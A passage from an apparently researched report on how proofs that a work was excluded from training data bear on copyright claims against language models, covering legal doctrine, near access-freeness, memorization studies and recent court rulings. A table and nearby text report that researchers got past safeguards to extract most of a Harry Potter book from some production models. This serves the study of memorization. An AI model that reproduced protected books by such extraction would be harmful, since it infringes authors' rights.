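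Exclusion evidence would be more useful for models that companies publish or export, because the agreement would then be meant to keep the excluded subject from criminals and small groups, who have fewer documents and experts and less computing power. Some governments already treat this as a matter for trade controls. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. An exporter under such rules could use an exclusion proof to show what it had left out of a model's training data, but the authorities would still have to test what the model could do.

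## The weight of exclusion evidence in a copyright claim

A court hearing a copyright claim must decide whether someone copied a particular work without permission. Exclusion proofs also concern particular works, so they suit a copyright claim much better than they suit a safety case, where a regulator worried about a hazardous subject wants to know what a model can do.

### Copying, access and independent creation

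Copyright protects an author's expression, but not the ideas or facts expressed. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a cookbook, whose text and photographs may be protected although anyone may use its method of cooking a dish. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen et al., 2023) describes a suit by the writer Jay Robert Nash against the broadcaster CBS, which had drawn heavily on his theory about the gangster John Dillinger and the evidence he had gathered for it. The court ruled that CBS had taken only unprotected facts. Likewise, anyone may repeat the almanac's figure of 84,000 for Port Ellery, but may not copy its description of the harbour at sunset.

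Infringement also requires copying. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1936), the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", but by some magic composed it anew, would be an author with his own copyright. The US Supreme Court made the same point in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) with the example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Independent creation is therefore a complete defence in US law.

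Rights holders seldom have direct evidence of copying, so they usually offer indirect evidence that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the work (access) and that the two works are substantially similar. If the similarity is striking enough, it can make up for missing evidence of access. The copying need not be conscious. A US court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied an earlier hit in "My Sweet Lord".

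A defendant can infringe a copyright without copying directly from the original. Andy Warhol made a series of portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Elkin-Koren and colleagues point out that a model trained on those portraits might infringe Goldsmith's copyright even if its developer never had the photograph. In music cases, plaintiffs usually show that the defendant heard a recording, and don't have to show that he saw the sheet music.

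British and EU law also require copying and leave facts free, but they differ from US law in ways that affect exclusion:

- American courts can excuse copying as fair use after weighing four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. The EU has a specific exception for text and data mining, which rights holders can opt out of if the use is commercial. The UK's exception covers only non-commercial research.
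- The EU's Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even an eleven-word extract can qualify for protection if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation.
- A separate right in the EU and the UK protects investment in a database, including a database of facts. Extracting a substantial part of the almanac's figures could infringe that right, although calculating the same figures from other tables would not.

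### Copying a work to train and containing it

A rights holder can claim that the developer copied a work to train a model, or that the model or its output contains the work. Courts may treat these claims differently. A training copy can stay inside the company, whereas a developer that publishes the weights may be distributing copies of any works they contain.

An exclusion proof nearly answers the first claim. If a novel is absent from every committed dataset that contributed to a model, the developer did not train that model on the novel. The proof has to cover every edition and file format. A publisher could supply the hashes for the search without giving the developer a copy of the book.

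A developer may download a pirated library, filter out a novel and only then commit to the dataset. A proof that the novel was excluded would be valid, but the developer would still have copied it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled the claim about the library, which a proof about training data would not have answered.

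A developer with a large corpus might find it easier to prove where everything in it came from than to prove that it excludes every work whose owner might sue. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a public trust that would license training data to commercial developers and check that they used nothing else. But a licence for one work doesn't always cover all the material in it. Cohen warns that training on a licensed derivative could still lead a model to copy the original without a licence.

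The second claim is harder to answer with a proof about files, because the model can learn a work's expression from other documents. The developer has to remove those as well, which is more feasible for a novel than for a hazardous subject.

### Why a novel is harder to rebuild than a fact

A model can't work out page 200 of a novel from the rest of the corpus the way it can work out a population from two tables. The novelist could have chosen differently at almost every word, and only copies of the book and texts based on it record those choices. Better reasoning therefore doesn't help a model recover long passages, just as it doesn't help with the door code.

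In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested this while checking their method for measuring memorization. They move through a book ten characters at a time, prompt a model with 50 tokens, and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. They count the passage as extracted if the probability is at least 0.1 percent.

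One check used Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole in-copyright books. Phi 4 could recite text from only four small places in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of them widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained on the book, could recite most of it. Another check ran Llama models on novels published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotes, the passage most likely to be recited, out of about 62,000 in one novel, had a probability of roughly one in ten quadrillion.

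These checks are the best evidence that excluding a work from training keeps a model from reproducing its expression. Phi 4's developer excluded whole books but not every quotation from them, and the model could still recite only the passages that other pages had quoted.

A developer who excludes a history book also needn't worry that the model will work out the same facts from other sources. That would defeat the purpose of excluding a hazardous subject, but it doesn't infringe copyright. The argument from absence to ignorance therefore needs only a much weaker premise 3, under which the retained documents may teach everything the book teaches as long as they don't contain its protected expression.

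Several kinds of document can still contain a book's expression after the book itself is removed from the training data. Pirated copies are the easiest to deal with, because a search for near-copies should find even a scan with typing errors.

Quotations are harder to exclude from training data, because reviews, essays and fan pages contain them. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing famous lines that appear all over the web. Repeating one such line may well be legal, since US courts excuse trivial copying and some quotation is fair use. But enough quotations could add up to much of a book. When Google showed snippets of scanned books, it avoided this problem by limiting the number of snippets and blocking some pages altogether. The court took those steps into account when it ruled in Google's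 favour.

A translation also carries the author's expression, but a search for matching words would miss it. A model trained on the Finnish edition of an English novel might recite long passages of the Finnish text, which would probably infringe the author's rights as well as the translator's. Publishers know which translations they have licensed, so a developer can easily get a list of those to exclude, but unlicensed translations are harder to find.

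Short phrases rarely raise a copyright problem in the United States, where copyright doesn't cover names, titles and slogans. Phrases at the heart of a work, such as "E.T. phone home", can be exceptions, and the EU's rule on short extracts leaves more room for a claim.

Exclusion proofs are weakest for characters. US courts can protect a sufficiently distinctive character apart from any particular text, and many pages besides the books describe Harry Potter in detail. A model trained on those pages could write a new story about him without copying a sentence from the books. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove every substantial description of him, much as they would to exclude a hazardous subject. An author's style doesn't raise this problem, because copyright doesn't protect style.

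### Near access-freeness

Some researchers have tried to limit copying without leaving works out. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a guarantee called near access-freeness, which compares a model with a "safe" model trained without access to a given work. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model answers the prompt *x* with the text *y*, and let safe_*C*(*y* | *x*) be the same probability for a model trained without the work *C*. In its strict version, the model is *k*-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work *C*, every prompt and every output,

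*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^*k* · safe_*C*(*y* | *x*).

The same limit then applies to the chance of producing anything substantially similar to *C*. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.2, so that its chance of reciting the whole passage is about 10⁻³⁵. If *k* is 20, the real model's chance is at most about a million times higher, or 10⁻²⁹.

A model whose developer has truly excluded *C* is its own safe model for that work, so *k* is 0. Near access-freeness is meant for works that stay in the corpus. Vyas and colleagues build such a model as follows:

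1. Split the corpus into two parts, so that each copyrighted work appears in only one of them.
2. Train a model on each part.
3. Give each possible output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scale the results up so that they add to 1.

In one example, each model recites a work from its own part of the training data half of the time and otherwise writes the same ordinary text as the other. Neither model recites the other's work, so the lower of the two probabilities for each work is zero, and the combined model recites neither. Ordinary text becomes twice as likely as under either model, so *k* is 1.

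The first step works only if the developer knows which documents share expression with *C*. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping documents by content or author, and also mention training the safe model only on text older than *C*. By that standard, a model like talkie is safe for every novel written after 1930, provided no later text leaked into its corpus.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues criticize such guarantees, including differential privacy, as both too strict and too lenient for copyright. They are too strict because they limit every kind of influence, while the law permits and even encourages some kinds. Anyone may use ideas, facts, and works in the public domain. The Supreme Court also accepted a song by the rap group 2 Live Crew as parody, although it copied significant parts of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The guarantees are too lenient because the model may pick up *C*'s expression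 from a derivative work that remains in the "safe" corpus.

Excluding a work from training can remove material that copyright doesn't protect and still leave in material that it does. A developer who drops a novel also loses its ideas, and one who drops the novel but keeps an unlicensed sequel may still have trained on the novel's expression.

Cohen also shows that a near access-free model can reproduce a work verbatim. The proof uses a contrived training method that indexes each work by its ideas and outputs the work whenever a user types those ideas. Suppose a user asks for "Advice in rhyme for proceeding in life", with a few more of the themes of a Dr. Seuss book. The model trained on the part of the data with the book gives the book probability 1 and everything else probability 0. The other model gives every text at least a tiny probability. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for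 each text therefore leaves only the book above zero, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 makes the book certain.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Vyas and colleagues' construction lets *k* vary with the prompt, and *k* is enormous on this prompt. Fixing *k* in advance doesn't solve the problem, because each answer may still leak up to *k* bits. Cohen constructs a model from which a user can recover the whole dataset over many queries.

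Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, argue that a defendant who copied from the plaintiff can't escape liability by showing that he would otherwise have copied the same thing elsewhere. Cohen agrees that near access-freeness fails as a defence on the issue of access, since the developer did train on the work. A developer who had excluded the work and everything based on it would have a real argument that there was no access, at least through the training data.

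### Cohen's clean room

Cohen's definition is modeled on an engineering practice. A company that wants to make a compatible product gives its engineers a description of what the original does but never lets them see the original. Any similarity between the two products is then due to independent creation.

For a model, the clean room for a work *c* is a training run on a dataset from which the developer has removed every document that "stems from" *c*, including copies, parodies and adaptations. A user is β-blameless if, for every copyrighted work, they would produce something similar to it with a probability of at most β when using the model from that work's clean room. The definition also counts similarity to works that the dataset never gave access to. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies with a probability of at most κ when using the real model.

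Cohen proves that training with differential privacy meets this definition for a "golden" dataset, in which at most one document stems from any copyrighted work. If the dataset gives access to *N* copyrighted works, then

κ = (*e*^ε · *N* + 1) · β + *N* · δ.

With an ε of 5 and 200,000 works, the first factor is about 30 million, so a user with a one-in-a-billion chance of copying in the clean room could have a chance of up to 3 percent in reality, even before counting δ. Cohen therefore regards the result as mostly theoretical. He thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of documents is feasible, but not one large enough for pretraining.

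For a single named work, exclusion gives a stronger guarantee and needs no added noise. If the developer removes everything that stems from the work, the real model is the clean-room model, so the user's risk of copying that work stays at β. But someone still has to decide which documents stem from the work.

Cohen also proposes a rule under which the provider would pay for a model's copying if the work appeared too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could check this by examining the data, and a committed dataset tied to the weights would assure them that it was the right data.

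### How much of a book a model can recite

Cooper and colleagues ran their sliding test on 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. Most models had memorized little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could recite only about 0.6 percent of random passages from the collection, but it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", it produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page Harry Potter book.

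The same model could recite less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The book was in Books3, which Meta had used for training. When a model can recite so little of a book, only evidence about the data can settle whether the developer copied it for training.

Companies that keep their weights private can add safeguards against recitation, but these don't always work. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from four models with private weights (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The table gives their best result for the first Harry Potter book.

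| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get past safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most of their attempts on eleven in-copyright books recovered no more than a tenth of the text.

Some larger claims about recitation are less reliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) claimed that models fine-tuned on an author's books could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of another, held-out book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes the figure. The figure counts any match of five or more words across 100 attempts per excerpt, while researchers normally require about 37 words in a row. The prompts were detailed summaries of the book's own passages, so a capable model could rebuild many short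 phrases from the words in the prompt.

The paper contains longer matches that Cooper accepts as real memorization. But it doesn't report running the whole procedure on books the models had never seen, which would show how much of the coverage arises without memorization. Cooper says people preparing lawsuits have wanted to cite the paper.

A proof of exclusion would be useful here because it identifies models that can serve as controls. If a developer had verifiably excluded a novel and its near-copies, and the five-word method still counted a fifth of the novel as "memorized", a court would have good reason to distrust the method. The developer could also use the proof to answer a false accusation. However, the developer could not attribute a match of several hundred words to chance.

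### What courts have decided

The two American rulings in this area, *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, held that training a language model on books can be fair use, with limits. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges in both cases noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. Cooper adds that the *Kadrey* judge thought harm to the market for the originals could count against fair use, but that these plaintiffs had not demonstrated it. Where training is lawful anyway, a developer gains less from proving that it left a book out. Such a proof would matter more in a later case that depended on how the developer acquired its books or on what its model reproduces.

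A court in Munich went further in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a suit the German music rights organization GEMA brought over song lyrics. It held that both the lyrics memorized in a model's weights and the lyrics the model outputs can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, when Ahmed and colleagues published their paper.

At the end of July 2026 the Munich Regional Court also ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The case concerned six well-known German songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements that the court found: copying the songs for training in the United States, copying them by memorization in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and producing and publishing the outputs. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which stores music with some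 loss. It also applied US law to the training and rejected fair use, partly because Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around download restrictions. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages.

If Suno had excluded the official recordings of the six songs, it could have answered the claim about copying those recordings for training. It might still have lost the memorization claim, because a cover version carries the same melody and lyrics in a different audio file. To protect a music company, an exclusion has to apply to every recording of a composition, including amateur ones.

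The High Court in London took a different view in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about an image generator, holding that the model was not itself an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs. Another part of Getty's case failed because the training had taken place outside the UK. The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as a direct contradiction of the Getty ruling.

An exclusion proof therefore carries different weight in Germany and the UK. Under the Munich court's approach, a developer that offers a model in Germany may be liable for what the weights contain, even if no user sees that content, so evidence that a song never reached the weights is directly relevant. Under the London court's approach, the weights are not a copy, so the proof matters mainly for training in the UK and for outputs.
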